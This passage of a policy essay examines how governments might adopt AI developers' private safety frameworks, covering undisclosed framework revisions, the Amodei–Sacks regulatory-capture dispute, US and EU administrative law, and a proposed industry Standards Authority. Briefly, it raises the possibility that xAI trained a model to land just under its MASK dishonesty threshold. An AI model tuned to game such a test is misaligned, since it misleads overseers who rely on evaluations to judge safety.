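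Something like this pressure already exists under voluntary frameworks. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Anthropic relieved the pressure in February 2026 by dropping its promise to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. A company under a fixed public threshold could not do that, so the pressure would affect its measurements instead, as it did at the banks.

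Gallagher's account of xAI may be a small example. In August 2025 the company wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the threshold didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just under the threshold. That score could easily be a coincidence, but an outsider can't tell whether xAI trained the model to pass.

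### The law can change when the document does

Under SB 53, a company that changes its framework also changes what the state can enforce. The safeguard is that journalists and rivals can read the new text and the company's reasons, and may notice if the company has loosened any of its rules.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers would have to find for themselves when AI developers revise their safety frameworks. He collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' published explanations of their revisions. He then traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies, recording whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered,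 when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The eight revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly identified 140 of these. For another 134 they named only the general type of commitment that changed, and for 118 they gave no indication. Zhu's main figure of 64% undisclosed combines the last two groups. A more lenient measure, which counts only the last group, gives 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them.

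Excluding new commitments, 230 of the 306 material changes (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it elsewhere. By the stricter measure, companies did not disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once referred to substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its capability levels, but it had dropped the doubling example and the dates from this one. Anthropic often publishes a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, but it did not do so for version 3.0 of its framework, its largest revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that version, 27 of which the company's explanation did not mention.

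Weaker wording isn't always a worse policy, because a company may drop a test that turned out to be useless. Zhu also counted commitments as weakened if they became stricter in one respect and looser in another, but the figure is still 70% without them. Whether an explanation "identifies" a change is a matter of judgement. Two other coders checked a sample, and their agreement with Zhu on this point fell below the usual standard, though their overall rates were only slightly lower than his.

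Versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did the first pass of coding and the checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases himself. No other human coded the texts independently. Anthropic is one of the companies under study, although the results are hardly favorable to it. Zhu has released the whole data set, so others can check it for bias.

Because most of the old and new texts are public, a patient reader can find undisclosed changes by comparing them, but few people will do that for every revision. By the stricter measure, the undisclosed share was 60% in the three explained revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to say whether the law had any effect, but there is no sign of improvement so far.

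Part of the reason may be that California requires a justification, and a company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but a sentence about making the safeguards "less prescriptive" could satisfy that. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change with its direction. In one revision he traced, Anthropic's published redline marked all five material changes, while the prose explanations alone would have left two of them undisclosed.

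A government that cites a private document by edition, as in the American helmet rule, avoids most of this. But a version number may not be enough to identify a framework. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed a file's text but kept the same address or label, and in two of them the changes were material. An agency that wanted to adopt "version 2" would have to keep its own copy.

An auditor who checks a company against its current framework has the same difficulty. That framework already includes every earlier loosening, so the auditor can truthfully report that the company has kept all its promises.

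### Amodei, Sacks and who gains

In 2026 the argument over who gains from a rule became a public quarrel between Amodei and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. It would also limit how fast developers could use AI to build better AI, and require safeguards to keep pace with what their models can do. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, and that Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture.

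In October 2025, after Anthropic backed SB 53, Sacks had already accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone in the field.

Sacks mainly argues that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many companies with small custom models cannot. He also objects to the scope of the rules. According to Quartz (2026), a framework that Anthropic proposed in June would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher.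 In a post that OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes, he adds that a start-up adapting an openly available model of that size would presumably take on all the duties.

Anthropic's usual answer is that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers, and the June proposal does so too. It would cover only companies that train a model above the threshold and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up earning $50 million would be exempt, whichever model it had adapted, unless its research spending passed $1 billion.

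Sacks may have a stronger argument about a draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices in the autumn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His argument depends on the bill's effect over time. As computing gets cheaper and companies grow, a fixed threshold covers more of them each year unless Congress changes it.

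Neither side dwells on how exemptions affect firms just above the revenue limit. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year and the limit is $500 million. The cost is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but almost 10% for one that has just passed the limit. The exemption protects the smallest firms but not those just above the limit, which are the most likely to catch up with the leaders. According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute that revenue limits spare them the burden. Large customers may, for example, demand the same audits from every supplier, including those the law exempts.

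Sacks also argues that Anthropic doesn't need a law to be careful. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies had a duopoly at the frontier. If two firms really were far ahead of everyone else, each would have to worry only about the other. Amodei says in an essay, reported in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He thinks only a legal mandate can guarantee that everyone complies.

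Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait for itself, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The public rule would therefore be stricter than the private one, the reverse of the worked example. This need not be hypocritical, because a company that waits 90 days alone loses 90 days to its rivals, but loses much less if they wait too. Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks.

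A wait that applies to every company could still favour whoever is ahead when it begins. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for pacing "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models had begun to undercut American ones. She and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe both told Tom's Hardware, for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that they think the companies' safety worries are sincere as well as commercially convenient. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, had also concluded that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. But a sincere author can still write a rule that suits the author's company. Being a venture capitalist doesn't make Sacks's arguments wrong either, but investors in start-ups also gain or lose depending on where the line falls.

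Liability was the third point of dispute. In his September post, Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes firms pay for harm from their products. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) developed the point by contrasting audits with liability. An audit costs a large firm little relative to its size, while liability grows with the harm a product causes, so a self-interested large firm would prefer audits. In the worked example, full liability would make the firm responsible for the whole $10 billion, and it would choose to spend $46 million on testing without any rule requiring it.

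Amodei answered in the November essay that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He gives up something valuable with the first statement, because a legal shield is among the main things an incumbent could gain from writing its own rule. The second also seems right for the largest harms, since a firm can't pay out more than it has.

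The draft bill is harder to defend than the essay, and some of its toughest critics want more regulation than Sacks does. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticises a statement about the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that federal policymakers had asked Anthropic to turn ideas it had advocated for months into legislative language. The draft's risk threshold came straight from California law, presumably the level of 50 people or $1 billion. Mowshowitz, a writer who favours much stricter rules, thinks that level is too high. He also objects that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model, and that the bill would override too much state law.

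Anthropic's private draft of a new public rule reused a level that California had adopted for a disclosure law. This is a respectable way to avoid inventing a number that suits the company. It also means that nobody reconsidered whether that level was right for a law that lets the government stop a model.

Sacks and Mowshowitz want opposite things from Congress, yet both complain that Anthropic's draft legislation falls short of what Amodei says in public. After the November essay, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his lobbyists were pushing for, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Anthropic has a partial defence, since the draft came before the essay and Cimino had already said the ideas on pacing were too new to put into statutory language.

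Others consider the whole plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, dismissed the essay, saying that laws are better than blog posts, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would cost Anthropic far more than audits would. A company facing a possible ban could gain from a moderate law even if the law had no effect on its rivals. The fixed-cost argument does not account for this.

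The next version of the bill should be better evidence than anything Sacks or Cimino has posted. Cimino has said that Anthropic will rewrite its language on state law and is open to a different risk threshold. Sacks's case will be much weaker if the new text is harder on Anthropic on both points and still exempts small firms, and stronger if only the compute threshold and the audits survive the negotiations.

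## Does the law let a government adopt a private text without reviewing it?

American law would not stop Congress from enacting Anthropic's draft bill exactly as the company wrote it. A court can strike down a statute because Congress lacked the power to pass it or because it violates someone's constitutional rights, but not because a lobbyist drafted it. For ordinary economic regulation, judges uphold a law if a legislator could rationally have thought it served a legitimate purpose, and a copied text can pass that test as easily as an original one.

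The other checks are political. Both chambers must pass the same text, the president can veto it, and voters can punish the members who supported it. Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 shows that these checks can matter. But legislators don't have to answer objections or explain their choice of wording, and they can vote for a bill they haven't read.

Legislatures have more trouble adopting future versions of a private text than adopting its current one. When a state law adopts a private code "as amended from time to time", state courts have often struck down the clause or read it as covering only the edition that existed when the law passed, because otherwise the private body would be writing state law. Under California's SB 53, a developer can also change the text that the state enforces, but the new text binds only that developer, so the arrangement is closer to an enforceable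 promise. A statute that made every developer follow Anthropic's policy, including later versions, would be much harder to defend.

### What a US agency has to do

An agency can issue a binding rule only if Congress has authorised it, and Congress has not yet let any agency set capability thresholds for AI developers in general. If Congress gave the Commerce Department that power and the department wanted to adopt OpenAI's High threshold for biology, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would require it to publish the proposal, invite comments and explain its final rule. Courts also require agencies to disclose the technical data they relied on and respond to significant comments.

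A biosecurity group might then ask why the rule compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and a start-up might object to the cost of the tests. A court could strike down the rule as arbitrary if the department ignored either comment, but the rule would probably survive if the department answered both and kept OpenAI's wording. The procedure is valuable because it makes officials defend the text in public, but it doesn't require anyone independent to examine the text.

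Courts give even less weight to a drafter's career. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to disqualify the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission from making a rule on television advertising to children. Advertisers had objected because he had already attacked such advertising in speeches. The court held that a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence that the official has an "unalterably closed mind". Federal ethics law bars officials from matters in which they have a financial stake, but sharing a former employer's assumptions does not count as one.

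Agencies can issue non-binding guidance, and rules that involve military or foreign affairs, without inviting comments. The US AI Safety Institute chose to invite comments on its 2024 draft guidance.

### Why the edition has to be fixed

An agency that cites a private document instead of reprinting it must also meet the requirements in the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018). The document must be published, and the people the rule affects must be able to obtain and use it. The agency must give the document's title, date, edition, author and publisher, and file a copy with the office. According to eCFR's *How does an agency request approval?* (2014), the agency must also summarise the material when it proposes the rule, so that people can comment without finding the original.

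The Director of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation by reference, but the conditions for approval concern the document's form and accessibility. A well-organised, accessible document would qualify even if it set a badly chosen threshold. The director presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation, so a company's document may qualify more easily than the agency's.

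The approval covers a single edition, as in the helmet rule, and the agency must publish a notice to change the edition. If later editions counted automatically, a company could change federal law by uploading a new file. Nobody would have had a chance to comment on the new text, and the agency would have approved words it had never seen. The copy on file would also guard against the unmarked edits Zhu found.

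A fixed edition can go out of date, though. The White House budget office tells agencies to review the standards they have incorporated every three to five years. An agency that had incorporated Anthropic's first policy in September 2023 would have been eight versions behind by its earliest review date. The public would have benefited because the law kept promises that Anthropic later loosened, but the law would also have kept ambiguities that Anthropic later fixed.

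### Would a company's framework pass the consensus test?

In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress told agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard anyway must report its reasons. Circular A-119, which the White House budget office last revised in January 2016 (OMB, 2016), explains how to carry out the act and lists five things a standards body's process must have.

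| Criterion | What the circular requires | What a single company's framework offers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms in a transparent process | Outsiders can read the result but have no right to take part |
| Balance | A broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates | One company decides |
| Due process | Published procedures, notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to other people's objections | Reasons for a change, usually after the company has made it |
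| Appeals | An impartial way to hear procedural complaints | None for outsiders |
| Consensus | General agreement, after fair consideration of objections | Approval by the company's leadership or board |

A framework meets none of the criteria. Anthropic's consultation of its trustees and its published redlines help readers, but they don't give a rival or a campaign group any part in the decision. It is also unclear whether the whole document would count as a standard, because OMB's definition covers test methods and management practices but excludes "institutional codes of ethics", and a framework contains something of each.

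An agency may use a private standard that fails the test when no suitable consensus standard exists, which is still the case for most of what frontier developers do. OMB asks the agency to weigh how closely the author's process resembled the five criteria, how much the standard protects the public, and whether small firms could comply. But such a standard doesn't get the legal preference for consensus standards, so an agency that would rather write its own rule doesn't have to explain why it didn't use a company's.

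OMB also separates methods of measurement from judgements about risk. Mainly empirical methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that "embody factors that are less objective", and each agency still decides how much risk is acceptable. The department could therefore adopt a company's procedure for running a virology test after a fairly light check, but it would have to justify for itself the score at which a developer must stop. This is a sensible way to divide a safety framework, given where the companies' expertise lies. However, the circular is a White House instruction to its own agencies. Outsiders can't sue to enforce it, and it doesn't bind Congress or the states.

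### Private bodies may propose, but officials must decide

The Constitution limits how much of a decision the government can hand to a private body. In 1935 Congress let large coal producers, acting with representatives of the miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers were making rules for competitors whose interests often conflicted with theirs. In 1940 the Court upheld a later scheme from Congress, in which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

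The coal companies were just as self-interested the second time, but an agency could now refuse them. The Supreme Court applied the same test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes. Phone companies pay a share of their expected revenue into it. A private non-profit estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the percentage that companies pay, which was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022.

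Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the private company's figures. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, replied that how often the FCC rejects the figures doesn't matter. It is enough that the recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". She added that a lack of rejections may not mean the FCC is inattentive, since the company might share its figures informally with the FCC before submitting them.

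This requirement is much weaker than independent review. An official who could have refused a company's threshold but signed it without reading it would satisfy the Constitution. The Administrative Procedure Act would rule out some of these cases, because it also requires the official to give reasons and answer comments. If the real discussion takes place before the formal submission, outsiders may never learn what the company first proposed.

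A capability threshold that an industry body drafted and an agency approved would probably survive a legal challenge. A challenger could argue that a threshold is different from a cost estimate, because the FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy, whereas choosing a threshold for biological weapons is certainly policy. But the coal boards proposed prices, which is policy too, and the Court treated their scheme as a model of a lawful one. The Court also refused to combine separate doubts about a scheme, so a vague instruction from Congress and heavy reliance on private drafters don't become unlawful together if each is lawful alone.

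The limit may weaken further. According to the law firm Venable (2025), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to express doubt that the Constitution bars private delegation at all.

### Agreements and secret rules

All of these checks apply to binding government rules. The White House Accord is not binding, so an agency has no rule to explain and a court has no delegation to strike down. About 400 scientists argued in October that voluntary commitments are not enough and asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

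Executive Order 14409, with its classified threshold, avoids the same duties for different reasons. The president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the intelligence work probably falls within the military exemption, and participation is voluntary. But the Freedom of Information Act still prevents the government from holding someone to a rule that it should have published and didn't, unless that person had actual notice of it. An agency also couldn't incorporate a secret framework by reference, because the people affected couldn't obtain it. So the government can keep the threshold secret only while it is voluntary, at least for companies that haven't seen it.

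Informal pressure is harder to deal with. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so whatever the companies agreed to in those talks could guide their conduct without the public having a text to comment on.

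The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 partly addresses this question. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses an advisory group that includes people from outside the government. The group needs a charter and a fairly balanced membership, and it must normally announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its papers. The president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs, is a committee of this kind. If federal officials asked the Accord's six signatories to recommend standards as a group, the act would probably apply to them too.

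The same officials could avoid the act by consulting the companies one at a time, because it doesn't cover individual advice. Groups made up entirely of government employees are also exempt. A private group can stay outside the act even if the government relies on it. For decades a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, rated candidates for federal judgeships at the Justice Department's request. The Supreme Court held in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) that the department was not "using" the committee in the act's sense, partly because the Association had formed and run it. AI companies that wrote a standard together and then gave it to the government could make the same argument.

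### What European courts require

The Meroni doctrine limits the powers that an EU institution may delegate. It comes from a 1958 case in which Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a levy that two private bodies in Brussels had calculated for the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission. The Court of Justice annulled the High Authority's decision. An institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, which it can supervise against objective criteria. It may not delegate a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The Court has since been more flexible about public EU agencies, but a committee of company employees is not a public agency.

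On paper, *Meroni* is stricter than the American test. In the US, a private body can propose a policy as long as an agency could refuse it, while *Meroni* suggests that some choices must stay with the public institution from the start. A standard that described how to test a hiring system would be fairly safe from challenge, but one that set an acceptable level of discrimination would be less so. The usual reply to such a challenge is that standards are voluntary, so the Commission delegates nothing when it asks a private body to write them.

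In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission publishes a reference to it. A European standards body writes these standards at the Commission's request. The case concerned a youth centre in Dublin built on crushed stone that swelled and cracked the floors, and the builder's dispute with the supplier depended on a standard for such stone. The judges relied on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, supervising its preparation and publishing the reference. Supervision is therefore part of the legal justification for letting private bodies write these texts.

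If the standards are law, people should presumably be able to read them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Public.Resource.Org had already won a narrower ruling in the United States in 2023, when an appeals court held that it could post standards that governments had incorporated into law because this was a fair use of copyrighted text.

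Under Article 40 of the AI Act, systems that follow listed standards are presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover, and the people who write the standards must seek a balanced representation of interests. Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that doesn't meet the request or neglects fundamental rights. The Commission's power to reject a standard is more credible because it can write a replacement.

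Article 56, on codes of practice, requires the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code is adequate. As enacted in 2024, it also let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU. The Commission did not do so when it approved the Code in 2025, which is why Meta could refuse to sign. None of these articles lets the EU adopt a developer's own framework directly. A developer that has not signed the Code can offer its framework as another way to comply, but the Commission then assesses it, and the result binds no other company.

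### The planned Standards Authority

American companies have since proposed a body that would fall almost entirely outside these rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. In September, the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies were working on the idea.

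Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, and the Trump administration was weighing a federal regulator in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then stalled. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, traces this to public opposition from Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia. The White House told the three companies to seek agreement within the industry first. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

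Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026) reports plans for the Authority to support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. That last function would turn private safety frameworks into a shared standard. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Christiano, who advised the government's testing centre and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of the people on the list had not been approached, so it shows whom the companies wanted as advisers more than who had agreed to serve.

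| | FINRA | The Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,200 firms | Undecided, with three founders |
| Who approves its rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No public body |
| Whether firms must join | Yes, for most brokers | No |
| Who decides which firms it covers | Congress and the SEC | The Authority |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion, with SEC review | Not settled |

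FINRA's supervision was looser at first. Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934 while the SEC held power in reserve, which its later chairman William O. Douglas called a shotgun behind the door. After self-regulation left gaps, Congress expanded the SEC's power over the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions in 1975. Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983, as Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* notes.

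FINRA faces constitutional challenges even though the SEC oversees it. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) describes a November 2024 ruling in which two of three appeals judges found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The majority twice noted that FINRA was not enforcing federal law in that proceeding. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads this as a hint that FINRA might fare worse in a case where it was. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects to FINRA's whole design on the grounds that it exercises executive power without officers appointed as the Constitution requires.

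The Authority would avoid these objections because membership would be voluntary, so it would exercise no government power for a court to take away. If Congress made membership compulsory, or banned the release of models that the Authority hadn't certified, the constitutional limit would apply, and Congress would have to give an agency the power to reject the Authority's rules. American law thus requires the least supervision for the voluntary version of the plan, which has no public overseer.

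Antitrust law applies to private standards. In the 1980s a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked a private fire-safety association to approve the tubing in its model electrical code, which many states and cities routinely wrote into law. Makers of steel tubing recruited about 230 new members to vote against the proposal, and it lost by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers could not escape antitrust liability by claiming they were petitioning the government. The association was private, and its voters had a financial interest and answered to no one.

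The case bears directly on the Authority. According to 李, the Authority would write the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation, while Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round and might come under its standards later. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". His company competes with theirs, but he raises the same question about who writes the rules as the plastic-tubing maker did.

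An open process would help the Authority. Under a 2004 law, a standards body that meets five criteria (openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus) can limit its own exposure to triple damages. A body run by three competitors wouldn't qualify, but one that admitted customers, academics, smaller developers and campaign groups on equal terms might. If it qualified, the 1995 act would also give its standards the legal preference that company frameworks lack. A federal agency that wanted a stricter rule would then have to explain why the Authority's standard was unsuitable. That is a reason to check whether the balance is real before treating such a body as a source of consensus.

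In California, the Authority's standard could gain some legal force without any official approving it, because SB 53 would hold a developer to the standard once the developer had written it into its own framework. A lax standard could also weaken the law in practice, since a company could cite it as the industry consensus that SB 53 refers to.

A serious argument for relying on private experts is that the government has too little AI expertise and writes rules too slowly to evaluate the laboratories itself. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), makes this argument but calls it incomplete, given the past failures of audited self-regulation. The Cato Institute argues that close federal supervision brings back the delays a private body was supposed to avoid, while loose supervision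 leaves public power in private hands.

Cato proposes that competing private bodies develop and run the tests, each overseen by an agency that knows the field. The government would either decide itself whether to fine a developer or block a model, or promptly review such decisions before they took effect. A single federal centre would set the capability thresholds, which keeps the most consequential choice away from the companies. Cato admits that developers might still shop around for the easiest evaluator. Its division between private testing and government decisions is close to OMB's distinction between a test method and a decision about risk.

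Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A private body could be properly subordinate to an agency even though the president can dismiss the agency's head for refusing the body's rules. Gadinis would rather copy the international accounting board, which began as a group of professional bodies. In 2001 board members gave up their firm affiliations and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board.

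Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, after the three companies made their plan. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audit requirements for AI that improves itself and to leave stricter state laws in place. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still counted a FINRA for AI as one of several ideas. They would prefer a new expert agency, which would have to publish its rules and answer comments before it could bind anyone.

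## Does it help to disclose who wrote what, and for whom?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires American agencies to explain their rules, but not to disclose who wrote the first draft or that person's employer. Reformers often propose disclosure first because it excludes nobody and costs little. Existing disclosure rules deal mainly with officials' finances, and hardly any cover where a text came from.

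### What officials have to declare

The main American rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It bars executive-branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they have a financial interest, and giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also applies when the interest belongs to an official's spouse, minor child or business partner, an organisation the official works for, or a firm with which the official is negotiating a job.

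The statute requires officials to recuse themselves from the decision. It doesn't require them to tell the public anything, though a separate law requires senior officials to file public reports of their assets. Officials who want to take part anyway can ask for a waiver. They must first disclose the interest in full to whoever appointed them, who can then decide in writing that it is too small to matter. For members of advisory committees, the appointing official only has to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can request a copy of a waiver, but they have to know it exists.

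Whether the statute covers work on an AI rule depends on how narrowly the rule is aimed. *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), the government ethics office's guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies as covered, but not a change in safety rules for all employers. A capability threshold that bound half a dozen AI developers would resemble the meat-packing rule, so an official with shares in one of them could not work on it. The same official could probably help write a national AI strategy, which would be closer to the rule for all employers.

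Past jobs count for much less than current interests. In another of the examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a waste company obeys the law. The engineer used to work for the company and will draw a pension of $500 a month from it. The pension doesn't disqualify the engineer, because nothing suggests that the checks will affect the company's ability to pay it, but the engineer should still consider whether a reasonable person would question their impartiality. By the same reasoning, someone who wrote a company's safety framework and then sold their shares could usually write the government's version too. The statute also doesn't cover Congress and the state legislatures, whose members and staff write laws like SB 53.

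### What the registers leave out

Lobbyists in Washington file quarterly reports that name the client, the money, the issues and bills, and the chambers and agencies they contacted, but they don't have to attach any text they handed over. A company that gives congressional offices a complete bill, as Anthropic did in 2026, could report it as a topic and a sum of money. The law also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, and a company might argue that this covers a draft an official asked for. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them.

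The EU is stricter about its scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and can alert it to serious risks. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, members must be independent of any AI provider, and their declarations of interests must be public. The public has no such right to see the declarations of the experts who wrote the Code of Practice.

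By contrast, participants in meetings of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of anyone else there, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. At a meeting of JTC 21, their AI committee, people hear only a speaker's name and country. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them, and some of the Observatory's sources suggested that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

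Some of this secrecy has a decent justification, because an engineer may speak more freely against their employer's position if nobody can report the remark. But that is a much stronger reason to withhold who said what than to withhold who attended and who was paying them.

### Ian Hogarth sells his shares

Britain went further than disclosure when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of its Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests developers' models, and Hogarth had invested in some of those developers. He had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools, according to a note at the end of the UK government's press release on his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The note doesn't list the companies.

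*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller firms, Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold his shares in all but Stability AI, and arranged to receive no personal gain from that investment. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had judged it out of scope.

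Officials calculated the sale price as of June 2023, when he took the job, and ignored any later change in value. If a stake was worth £100,000 that month and £300,000 when he sold it a year later, he would receive £100,000. He therefore had nothing to gain from a slow sale, or from any decision he made that raised the company's value while he was looking for a buyer.

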